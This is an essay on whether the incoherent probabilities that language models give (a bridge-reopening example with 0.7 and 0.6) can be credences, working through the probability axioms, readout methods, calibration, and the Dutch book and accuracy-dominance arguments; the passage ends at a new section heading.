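# Whether incoherent probabilities from language models can be credences

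## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are computer programs that continue text, and people sometimes ask them for probabilities. Suppose a model is asked how likely a closed bridge is to reopen by June, and it answers 0.7. In a separate conversation, it is asked how likely the bridge is *not* to reopen by June, and it answers 0.6. Exactly one of the two claims will turn out true, yet the numbers add up to 1.3. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses the same pair of numbers to illustrate a practical danger. Software that acts on any claim rated above one half would act on both a claim and its negation.

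Let p be the claim that the bridge will reopen, not-p its negation, and q the claim that the council will charge a toll this summer. The model gives q a probability of 0.3 and "p and q" a probability of 0.4, so it assigns a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts.

Such a model may have irrational degrees of belief about the bridge, as a muddled person might, or it may have no degrees of belief about the bridge and merely produce text in the form of a probability. Which of these is true matters to people who build and test these systems. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. Many of those researchers want models to report their confidence honestly, which a model can do only if it has some degree of confidence to report.

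### What a credence is

Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief in a proposition, usually on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The everyday word is "confidence", and Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, suggests that newcomers read "a 50% credence that it will rain" as being 50% confident of rain. Credence differs from all-or-nothing belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and she is at least twice as confident of this as she is that Vienna will be sunny tomorrow.

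On the usual view, a credence is not a belief about a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that someone who believes with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France has a very strong belief about Paris and need not have any opinion about chances. Lennertz discusses Amy, who is half confident that her package has arrived. Amy knows that the objective chance of this is already 0 or 1, because the delivery is in the past, but her confidence is still 0.5.

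Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that a credence is a belief about how probable a body of evidence makes a claim. On their view the degree is part of what a person believes, while on the traditional view it is a feature of the believing. A common objection uses a variant of Amy's case in which a mathematician tells her that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and she cannot work out whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so she should not believe that the evidential probability is about one half, yet a credence of about one half seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy may accept the thought that the probability is about one half as a guide to action without being committed to its truth. The bridge case is puzzling on either view. If credences are beliefs about evidential probability, then 0.7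 for p and 0.6 for not-p amount to two inconsistent beliefs, and people can hold inconsistent beliefs.

### The rules that the numbers break

A set of credences or stated probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the axioms of probability, and any violation of them is incoherence. In plain words the axioms are these:

1. No claim has a probability below 0.
2. A claim that is bound to be true, such as "the bridge will reopen or it will not", has probability 1.
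3. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Axiom 3, additivity, extends to longer lists of incompatible claims by adding one claim at a time. If the bridge must reopen in May, in June or later (counting "never" as later), the probabilities of those three outcomes add up to 1.

The complement rule takes two steps to derive. Since p and not-p cannot both be true, Pr(p or not-p) = Pr(p) + Pr(not-p). Since "p or not-p" must be true, that sum is 1, so Pr(not-p) = 1 − Pr(p). A model that gives p 0.7 and not-p 0.6 breaks this rule, because its answers add up to 1.3. It could comply by lowering not-p to 0.3 or p to 0.4, and the axioms don't settle which number should change. Answers of 0.2 and 0.5 also break the rule, because they add up to only 0.7.

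The conjunction rule follows from additivity. Since q can be true in two incompatible ways, with p or without it, Pr(q) = Pr(p and q) + Pr(not-p and q). The last term cannot be negative, so Pr(p and q) cannot exceed Pr(q). For the toll figures to satisfy this equation, the model would have to give "the bridge stays shut and there is a toll" a probability of −0.1.

That derivation relies on the fact that logically equivalent claims have equal probabilities. If a and b are equivalent, then exactly one of a and not-b is true, so Pr(a) = 1 − Pr(not-b), which is Pr(b). A coherent source of probabilities must therefore assign the same probability when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

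Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences satisfy these axioms. Its defenders argue that incoherent credences expose an agent to guaranteed betting losses, or that they are needlessly inaccurate.

### How to get a probability out of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token in its vocabulary. As Keeling and Street describe the process, the model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adjusts each list in light of the others. The final layers give each candidate token a score and convert the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To write, the system picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Who directed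 Fight Club?" it may pick "David" and then, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher".

Every such model computes a valid probability distribution, but it ranges over the tokens that might follow one particular text. The bridge case involves two texts, the question about p and the question about not-p, and the model computes a separate distribution for each. Each distribution adds up to 1, but that doesn't require a model that answers "0.7" to one question to answer "0.3" to the other.

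To get a probability for a proposition, a researcher needs a further method, called a readout. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, called a stated probability. Because the model's answer is sampled, another run may produce a different number. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classifies the numbers a model prints as "a separate observable channel" from the token probabilities that generate text.

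Researchers can also ask a model a yes-or-no question without using a lottery, such as "Will the bridge reopen by June?", and record the token probability of "yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, while "perhaps" would neither affirm nor deny it. Formulas exist for pooling such answers, but philosophers dispute them.

Another readout is frequency. If the researcher asks the same question a hundred times and gets "yes" seventy times, the readout is 0.7. For one-word answers sampled from the unaltered distribution, this frequency approaches the token probability as the number of trials grows. But users can alter the distribution. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens it, and other settings restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Keeling and Street observe that near-unanimous answers may then reflect the settings more than the model.

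Finally, a researcher can train a probe, a small separate program that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers). The probe's output can serve as a probability. Keeling and Street grant that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth. Whether the model attaches a degree of confidence to each proposition is a further question.

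These readouts can disagree. A single model might write 0.7 for the bridge, put 0.9 on "yes", answer "yes" in all of 100 samples at a low temperature, and yield 0.55 through a probe. Li and colleagues accept that a language model therefore has no single probability for an answer. "The model gives p 0.7" always means that it does so by a particular readout, which in the bridge case is the stated probability. If the token probabilities of "yes" for p and not-p were 0.7 and 0.3, the same model would be incoherent by one readout and coherent by another. We would then need an argument that one of them is closer to what the model believes.

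### Calibration is a different property

Much research on model confidence is about calibration, which is easy to confuse with coherence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated when its announced probabilities match observed frequencies. Across the many claims to which a calibrated model gives 0.7, for example, 70 percent are true. Coherence depends only on how the probabilities relate to each other, so anyone can check it in May, before the fate of the bridge is known.

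A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its probabilities are incoherent. In a made-up case, a model gives probabilities that each of twenty closed bridges will reopen and that it will not. For ten of them it gives 0.7 to reopening and 0.6 to not reopening, and four of the ten reopen. For the other ten it gives 0.7 to reopening and 0 to not reopening, and all ten reopen. Fourteen of the twenty claims rated 0.7 are true, which is 70 percent. Six of the ten claims rated 0.6 are true, and none of the ten rated 0 are. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on these forty claims, although its two probabilities for each bridge add up to 1.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, rather than 1.

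A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose it gives every bridge a 0.9 probability of reopening and a 0.1 probability of staying shut, but half of them stay shut. Neither property guarantees that the probabilities carry any information about the individual case. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe a predictor that always outputs the model's overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated but gives easy and hopeless questions the same score. Li and colleagues give a similar example for coherence, a system that sorts items under three labels and always answers one third to "is it this label?" and two thirds to "is it one of the others?"

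What the calibration is about also matters. Training on text rewards a model for matching how often tokens follow one another, and a false sentence may be a very plausible continuation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* warns that success at matching these frequencies entails nothing about the truth of statements.

### The disqualification argument

People often argue that model outputs are not credences because credences must be coherent and model outputs are incoherent. The full argument, including a step this short version leaves unstated, is as follows.

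1. A set of states can be credences only if it is coherent.
2. The probabilities that a language model outputs are incoherent.
3. Those outputs reveal the states that would have to be the model's credences, so that incoherent outputs mean incoherent states.
4. Therefore neither the outputs nor the states behind them are credences.

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the closely related argument that the way language models work guarantees incoherent predictions, which limits in principle how far they can be agents.

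The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. In the short form of premise 1, "must" is ambiguous between a constitutive claim and a normative one. According to the constitutive claim, a state has to be coherent, fully or to some degree, to be a credence at all. The pair 0.7 and 0.6 would then be like sliding a bishop straight up a chessboard, which is not a move in chess. According to the normative claim, credences ought to be coherent but are still credences when they are not, so the pair would be more like leaving the queen where a pawn can take it, which is a bad move. Premise 1 is the constitutive claim in its strictest form. Probabilism is a normative claim, so it does not by itself support the argument. If anything, it counts against it, since a norm against incoherent credences would have little purpose if there could not be any.

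The comparison with chess is imperfect. Chess has a rulebook, but whether coherence is one of the rules that define credences is in dispute. A bishop's move can be illegal outright and on its own, whereas neither 0.7 nor 0.6 is wrong on its own, and incoherence comes in degrees. An illegal move also doesn't end the game, since the player takes it back and carries on. A milder constitutive claim similarly tolerates lapses as long as enough of the system is coherent.

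Hofweber and colleagues take the normative side. They think it is reasonable to demand that a model assent to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, but they don't make this part of their definition of a credence. A model that fails the demand is less rational. They also distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, who fails to meet a standard, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which the standard does not apply. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, come closer to the constitutive side because they propose conditions for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists those conditions as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

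Someone who accepts a mild constitutive claim can still deny that the outputs are incoherent enough to matter. Part of any violation may be noise that would average out if the researcher repeated or reworded the question. The incoherence that remains is persistent incoherence. The size of the violation also matters. The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.6, by squared distance, is 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.15 in each number. For 0.7 and 0.31 the change is only 0.005, and it would be strange to deny that someone has beliefs because of so small an error. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach, with coherence as a reference point from which to measure distances. This reply does not answer premise 1 as it stands, because any violation, however small, breaks a strict requirement. But Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior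 in Language Models*, note that human judgments break the axioms too, so the strict requirement threatens to leave people without credences.

That leaves premise 3, the link between outputs and states. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation refutes the combination of two hypotheses, that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the readout reflects them faithfully, without showing which is false. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects only noisily, and try to infer it from many answers together. On that approach, 0.7 and 0.6 might be two noisy measurements of a single credence in p of about 0.55.

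One could also deny premise 3 by arguing that the model has no credences for its outputs to reveal and only imitates the way people write about likelihood. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. If the model is only imitating, its numbers are not credences, but incoherence is not the reason, because they would not be credences even if they added up to 1.

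## What the Dutch book and accuracy theorems prove

The usual case for coherence rests on two theorems. The Dutch book theorem shows that anyone who prices bets by incoherent probabilities can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. The accuracy theorem shows that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but there is disagreement about what it implies for an agent who gives 0.7 to the bridge reopening by June and 0.6 to its not reopening by then. In particular, it is disputed whether either theorem supports the claim that such an agent has no credences about the bridge.

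### From prices to a sure loss

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), although he mentioned the book of bets only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports much debate about what he meant to show with it. Bruno de Finetti gave the theorem its classic form in 1937. Both men tied credences to prices. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the bridge reopens by June (call this proposition p) and nothing otherwise. If an agent considers 70 cents the fair price, so that she would as soon sell the ticket as buy it, then 0.70 is her betting quotient for p. The argument treats that quotient as her credence.

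Suppose her quotient for not-p is 0.60. She pays 70 cents for the ticket on p and 60 cents for the ticket on not-p, $1.30 in all. Exactly one ticket will win and pay a dollar, so she loses 30 cents whatever happens to the bridge, and she could have worked this out before she bought anything. If her quotients were 0.2 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 70 cents. She would owe a dollar on one of them and again lose 30 cents.

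The toll figures, 0.3 for q and 0.4 for "p and q", fail in the same way. The agent buys a ticket on the conjunction for 40 cents and sells a ticket on q for 30 cents, so she starts 10 cents down. If the bridge reopens and there is a toll, she collects a dollar on the conjunction and pays out a dollar on q. If there is a toll but the bridge stays shut, she only pays out the dollar. If there is no toll, no more money changes hands. She loses at least 10 cents in every case and $1.10 in one of them.

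Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, proves the general theorem one axiom at a time. An agent with a negative price for a ticket would pay someone to take a ticket that can never lose money. An agent who prices a certainty below a dollar will sell it for that price and then have to pay out the full dollar, and if she prices it above a dollar, she will buy it at a loss. Additivity concerns two claims that cannot both be true. If she prices a ticket on "one or the other" above the sum of their separate prices, she will buy the joint ticket and sell the two separate ones. The payouts cancel in every case, so she loses the difference in price. If she prices the joint ticket too low, she loses the difference by making the reverse trades.

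The theorem would prove little without its converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. The converse is that if the quotients obey the axioms, no combination of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. Calculated with coherent probabilities, the expected net payoff of each ticket bought or sold at its own price is zero, and so is that of any combination of tickets. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected payoff, so no such combination exists. Hájek illustrates why the converse is needed by pointing out that everyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) combine the theorem and its converse, stating that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody who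 bets against them can guarantee a profit.

These results become an argument about rationality only with further premises:

1. An agent's credences match her betting quotients.
2. There is a Dutch book at her quotients if and only if they are incoherent.
3. If there is such a book, she is open to a loss come what may.
4. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.
5. Therefore an agent with incoherent credences is irrational.

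Only the second step is mathematics. The fourth step is the normative premise, and Hájek notes that it relies on an ideal of rationality suited to logically omniscient agents rather than humans.

### Trouble with the bets

People's betting prices often differ from their confidence. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may pay 80 cents for an even chance of getting it. A ticket on a claim that nobody will ever verify may be worthless to a buyer who is nearly certain of the claim. The standard repair is to state the prizes in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, rather than money. But theorists usually obtain utilities from a representation theorem, another of Ramsey's ideas. If an agent's preferences obey certain rules, such as transitivity, the theorem shows that she can be described as maximising expected utility according to some utility function and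 some probability function. Hájek observes that the Dutch book may then be redundant, since the representation theorem is already an argument for coherence. If credences are instead tied only loosely to prices, a result about rational prices might imply nothing about credences.

Step 3 relies on the package principle, which says that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. The agent with quotients of 0.70 and 0.60 finds each ticket fair at its price. It doesn't follow that she would pay $1.30 for the pair, and she won't if she notices that the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. Hájek describes two kinds of case in which it is reasonable to reject the principle. In the first, two prizes are each too small to cover a bus fare but large enough together. In the second, one bet affects another. For example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his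 wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes him less likely to win the second.

A defender can restrict the argument to bets that don't interfere with each other. Hájek replies that some agents may be incoherent only about matters where the bets do interfere, so the restricted argument would not apply to them. This is a fair objection to the general theorem, but it has little force in the bridge example. If the stakes are small and the agent's purchases don't affect the repairs, her remaining reason to value the pair below $1.30 is that she sees it must pay exactly one dollar. She then has two conflicting valuations of the same pair.

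The example also works in reverse, which should worry anyone who rests the argument on lost money. The agent is as willing to sell at her prices as to buy, so somebody could buy both tickets from her for $1.30 and collect his dollar, leaving her 30 cents better off whatever happened. Hájek argues in other work that if the possibility of a sure loss shows that incoherence is foolish, the possibility of a sure gain should show that it is shrewd. His repair is to consider all the bets that an agent finds fair *or better than fair*. Coherent agents then take sure gains too, since anyone should pay 90 cents for a ticket that is bound to return a dollar. But an incoherent agent will accept a set of such bets that is certain to lose, and no coherent agent will.

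Even so, she may never meet a bookmaker, and she can decline to bet if she does. Hájek compares her to a traveller who could die painfully in Venice only by going there, which is hardly a reason to stay away. The bets exist even if the bookmaker is neither clever nor malicious, but the mere possibility of loss gives her little practical reason to revise her opinions.

A practical reason to have coherent credences might also be the wrong kind of reason. David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture people with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be a very bad idea, but this would not show that the credences were faulty as a view of the world. Joyce (1998) makes the same objection in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. He reads the Dutch book argument as giving a prudential reason to have coherent credences, whereas an epistemologist wants a reason based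 on how well they represent the world.

### The bets as a sign of inconsistency

Ramsey's text suggests a better reading. He wrote that the choices of a person who violated the laws would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd, and only then added that a cunning better could exploit this. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this version, in which the sure loss only illustrates a defect that exists even without a bookmaker. The agent puts two values on one thing, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". She values the pair of tickets at $1.30 when it is described as two tickets, but at $1 when it is described as a guaranteed dollar.

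This reading answers the objections that nobody may offer the bets, that the agent may refuse them, and that the bookmaker may take the side that enriches her, because a sure gain at her prices reveals the same double valuation as a sure loss. It still depends on the package principle, that two individually fair bets must be fair together. Someone who rejects this principle will deny that the agent ever valued the pair at $1.30.

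Hájek also questions the word "inconsistency". An agent who values two different but logically equivalent descriptions differently may have failed to notice the equivalence, which would be an omission rather than a contradiction. The agent might still fall short of ideal rationality, since an ideally rational agent would notice.

Christensen accepts that the sure loss is a symptom, but he thinks that explaining it by a double valuation wrongly places the fault in the agent's preferences rather than her credences. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) starts from a comparison with ordinary belief. A person who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, and so, in much the same way, does a person who is more confident of P than of "P or Q". Christensen finds it implausible that the second person's mistake is fundamentally in her preferences. He therefore replaces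 premise 1, which identifies credences with prices, with a normative link: a credence of 0.7 *sanctions as fair* a price of 70 cents, whatever the agent would actually pay. He then considers a "simple agent" who values only money and values every dollar equally. He concludes that if such an agent's credences sanction as fair a set of bets that logically guarantees a loss, the credences themselves are defective, and he extends this conclusion to agents with richer interests.

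Susan Vineberg objected that "sanctioning as fair" is vague, and that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. Joyce has a related worry that every reading in this family must assume that credences should add up in order to show that the agent's *beliefs*, as opposed to her valuations, vary with the description. Suppose that she gives 0.7 to p, 0.6 to not-p and 1 to "p or not-p". Someone will see these three credences as two opinions about one thing only if they already expect the third to equal the sum of the other two, which is the axiom in dispute. So the depragmatized argument makes a good case that incoherent credences produce inconsistent valuations in an agent who bets by them, but it needs a further principle to show that the fault lies in the credences.

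### From credences to a sure error

Joyce tries to locate the fault there directly, with an argument that does not involve money. He distinguishes guessing from estimating. If a batter gets three hits, guesses of two and ten are equally wrong, but two is a much better estimate than ten. An estimate may even be a number that cannot be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits. For Joyce, a credence is like an estimate of a truth value, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A credence of 0.7 in a true claim is not exactly right, but it is closer than 0.4. His Norm of Gradational Accuracy requires a rational agent to aim for credences that she judges to be as close to the truth as possible.

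The most familiar measure of the distance is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between credences and truth values. If the bridge reopens, the truth values of p and not-p are 1 and 0, and the pair (0.7, 0.6) scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. If it doesn't reopen, the pair scores 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. Here are the same sums for two coherent alternatives:

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if the bridge reopens | Score if it does not |
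|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Lower scores are better, so (0.55, 0.45) beats (0.7, 0.6) by 0.045 whether or not the bridge reopens. This is called accuracy dominance, and it means an agent can tell that (0.55, 0.45) is closer to the truth before she knows anything about the bridge. Not every coherent pair dominates (0.7, 0.6), as the last row shows. If the agent keeps 0.7 for p and lowers not-p to 0.3, her score improves a lot if the bridge reopens but worsens a lot if it stays shut. By the Brier score, a coherent pair dominates (0.7, 0.6) only if its credence in p is between about 0.526 and 0.570.

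The gain is the same either way for a geometric reason. In a square with the credence in p along the bottom and the credence in not-p up the side, the two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The incoherent pair (0.7, 0.6) lies off this line, and the perpendicular from it meets the line at (0.55, 0.45). These two points form a right-angled triangle with either corner, and its longest side runs from the incoherent pair to the corner. The Brier score is squared distance, so by Pythagoras's theorem the incoherent pair scores 0.45 = 0.045 + 0.405 if p is true and 0.65 = 0.045 + 0.605 if p is false. The 0.045 is the squared distance to the line, and the incoherent pair's score is worse than that of (0.55, 0.45) by this amount in both cases.

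The same construction works on the other side of the line, as in Joyce's example of credences of 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8. If the penalty is the average Brier score in dollars, these credences cost 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false, while 0.7 and 0.3 cost 9 and 49. With more claims, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, and the line becomes the convex hull of the possible truths, which is the set of all their weighted averages. De Finetti proved that the points of this hull are exactly the coherent assignments. Moving from any point outside the hull to the nearest point in it brings the assignment closer to every possible truth.

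Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result from the Brier score to every score that is continuous, additive across claims and strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if an agent expects to do best by reporting her actual probability and worse by reporting any other. Predd and colleagues check this for someone who is 0.6 confident of a claim. Under squared error, her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she exaggerates to 0.65. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between her report and the truth value, exaggerating to 0.65 lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and claiming to be certain lowers it to 0.40.

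Their theorem applies to any strictly proper score of this kind. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible case, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. For the Brier score and its relatives, the second claim follows from strict propriety. If another forecast never did worse than a coherent one, its expected score, calculated with the coherent forecast's probabilities, would be at least as good, which strict propriety rules out. The proof of the first claim replaces squared distance with a more general kind of divergence and again projects the incoherent forecast onto the hull.

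Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces the continuity condition with a weaker one and proves that it cannot be weakened further. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) reports a proof by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that, for a large class of strictly proper scores, avoiding domination is equivalent to de Finetti's coherence for prices. For these scores, the sets of numbers that allow a sure betting loss are therefore the same ones that are less accurate than some alternative however things turn out.

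An undominated forecast can still be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar mention a coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Nobody can improve on his forecasts in *every* possible case, because they would be unbeatable if all stocks did rise by that much.

### Choosing a way to measure error

The accuracy argument depends on which score is used. Under the plain gap, which theorists call the absolute value score, coherence has no advantage in the bridge example. If the bridge reopens, the incoherent pair (0.7, 0.6) scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and so does the coherent pair (0.55, 0.45). If it stays shut, both score 1.1. With three claims, an incoherent agent can even have the lower, and so better, score. Suppose the bridge must reopen in May, in June or later. A coherent agent who gives each outcome one third scores 4/3 whatever happens, while an incoherent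 agent who gives each outcome 0 scores 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses this comparison to show that the argument needs a reason to rule out the absolute value score.

Joyce's first reason was a condition on mixtures, which says that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be strictly more accurate than either. He argued that if a step in some direction doesn't improve accuracy, a second step of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. Patrick Maher replied that this intuition supports only a weaker condition, that the halfway set is at least as accurate as the other two. He then proved that some measures meet the weaker condition and all of Joyce's other conditions but do not support the theorem.

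Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew offered conditions that single out the Brier score, but one of them ties inaccuracy to straight-line distance, with no explanation of why that is the right distance. Using street-grid distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps, gives the absolute value score instead.

In 2009 Joyce argued that any coherent set of credences could be the uniquely rational response to some evidence, for instance evidence that those numbers are the objective chances. He concluded that an accuracy measure is illegitimate if it ranks some rival at least as good in every case and better in some, because the coherent set would then not be uniquely rational. Hájek objects that not every coherent set could be a set of chances, since some credences are about the chances themselves, and it is not obvious that such claims have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy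 suggests that the objection might extend to claims about ethics or mathematics, and it adds a worry about circularity. If a mischievous god told an agent that an incoherent set of credences was the uniquely rational response to her evidence, a parallel argument would rule out any measure that ranked a rival above that set in this way. The obvious reply is that she shouldn't believe the god, but a probabilist who gives it is assuming that incoherent credences are irrational, which the argument was supposed to prove.

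Later work by Robert Williams and Pettigrew derives the strictly proper scores in a different way, starting from Ramsey's remark about yellow toadstools. Ramsey said that if someone must have the same degree of confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion that are. Williams and Pettigrew require that, among assignments that give every claim the same credence, a measure of inaccuracy must rank as most accurate the one that matches the proportion of truths. Given additivity and continuity, this condition yields exactly the strictly proper scores. For example, exactly one of the three outcomes for the bridge is true, so the best uniform credence should be one third, but the absolute value score rates 0 as the most accurate. This seems to be a good objection to the absolute value score, and it doesn't presuppose that credences in different claims must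 add up. Someone who rejects additivity as a condition on scores can still resist it.

### From dominance to irrationality

Even if the score is settled, the argument still needs a rule of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the rule that it is irrational to adopt an option if another option is better in every possible case and is not itself open to the same kind of criticism. There are several attempts to reject this rule, although it sounds hard to deny.

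Aaron Bronfman noticed that different legitimate scores may recommend different replacements for incoherent credences. If every replacement that is sure to do better by one score risks a heavy penalty by another, an agent might reasonably keep the credences she has. This gives little reason to keep the bridge pair, (0.7, 0.6), at least for the two best-known scores, because (0.55, 0.45) dominates it by both. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. By this score, the coherent pairs that dominate the bridge pair are those with a credence in p between about 0.529 and 0.576, a range that overlaps almost entirely with the Brier range.

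Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson's objection also uses the numbers 0.7 and 0.6. An agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and she has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, every pair that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7. Moving to one of those pairs would mean giving up the one credence that her evidence fixes, so perhaps she should keep the credences she has. One can reply that evidence for a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence for a 0.3 chance of tails, and so supports (0.7, 0.3), although that pair does not dominate hers, as the table above shows. Like the axioms, the dominance theorem does not determine which number should change, which depends on the evidence.

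A stranger objection involves a mind-reader who controls whether X is true. If an agent's credences in X and not-X are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, he makes X true. If she has any other credences, he makes X false when her credence in X is above one half and true otherwise. The pair (0.85, 0.15) scores better than (0.8, 0.1) whether X is true or false. If X is true, for example, the scores are 0.045 and 0.05, where lower is better. But if the agent switches to (0.85, 0.15), the mind-reader makes X false, and her score rises to 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew concede that incoherence is rational here and confine the dominance rule to cases in which an agent's credences don't influence the facts. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein hold that the rule does apply to credences, though not to actions, because credences are meant to fit the world and actions are meant to change it. Neither response helps the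 disqualification argument much, because if 0.8 and 0.1 could ever be the rational credences to have, they are credences.

The choice of which claims to score also causes a difficulty. An agent with credences of 0.55 in p and 0.45 in not-p scores at least 0.405. If she dropped her opinion about not-p, she would score 0.2025 or 0.3025, which is better in both cases, so she could improve her score just by having fewer opinions. Defenders of the argument therefore compare only credences in the same claims. Averaging the scores avoids the problem, but then an agent whose only opinion is certainty in a tautology gets a perfect score. Jennifer Carr began the study of comparisons between credences in different sets of claims, and Pettigrew has proved that no way of making them satisfies every attractive condition.

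None of these objections justifies the pair 0.7 and 0.6 for the bridge. Nobody in that example is reading minds, the claims are fixed, and the common scores agree on a better pair. Where the objections succeed, they count against the claim that incoherence is always irrational.

### Incoherent credences as the target of both arguments

Both arguments, as philosophers usually give them, are criticisms of agents with incoherent credences, so they presuppose that an agent can have incoherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a credence function as an assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 to the claims on which someone has an opinion, and only some credence functions are probabilistic. Joyce likewise sets out to score every credence function, coherent or not, so that he can compare them. Both arguments conclude in favour of probabilism, a norm that some of those credence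 functions violate.

The theorems are separate from the arguments that use them to show that incoherent credences are irrational. Predd and colleagues define a forecast as any list of numbers between 0 and 1, so their theorem holds whether or not the numbers represent anyone's beliefs. A defender of the constitutive claim, that a state must be coherent to be a credence, can therefore accept the mathematics but not the usual inference to irrationality, because on her view nobody ever has incoherent credences.

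Someone who denies that incoherent probabilities can be credences might argue that an agent with credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would regard a sure loss as fair, that no agent could do this, and that no agent therefore has such credences. The theorems don't support the second step, because neither limits how foolish an agent can be. Defending that step requires a theory of what agents or beliefs are.

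A person who fully believes both that the bridge will reopen and that it won't is certain to be wrong about one of the two, and we criticise her for what she believes. Joyce mentions a view on which an attitude counts as a belief only if its holder is committed to regarding it as successful just when it is true. On that view a false belief is still a belief, because a belief has to be subject to the standard of truth but doesn't have to meet it. Similarly, being subject to a standard of accuracy might be part of what makes a state a credence, and a state subject to that standard can still miss it by 0.045.

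A betting account can rule out incoherent probabilities as credences by defining credences as *coherent* betting prices. The definition alone then excludes 0.7 and 0.6. It would exclude them even if incoherent prices had never lost anyone money, just as a definition that admitted only multiples of 0.1 would exclude 0.55. The theorem explains why someone might want prices to be coherent, which is a reason for a norm.

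De Finetti's own definition doesn't have this consequence. According to Joyce, de Finetti often wrote as if a person's credences were the numbers she would report in a game with a quadratic penalty. On that definition, a careless player who reported 0.7 and 0.6 would have those credences. Joyce rejects the definition for another reason. He compares it to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure, which he considers a mistake because it takes an argument to show that thermometers measure anything important or that different thermometers agree. He thinks it takes the same kind of argument to show that penalty games measure credences.

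Defining credences through the representation theorem comes closer to ruling out incoherent ones. If an agent's credences just are the probability function that the theorem derives from her preferences, then an agent whose preferences violate the theorem's axioms has no credences. Again, the exclusion results from choosing to define credences as the output of that method. One could equally conclude that the method works only for agents who satisfy the axioms and that other agents need a different method.

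### Loss and error without a stake

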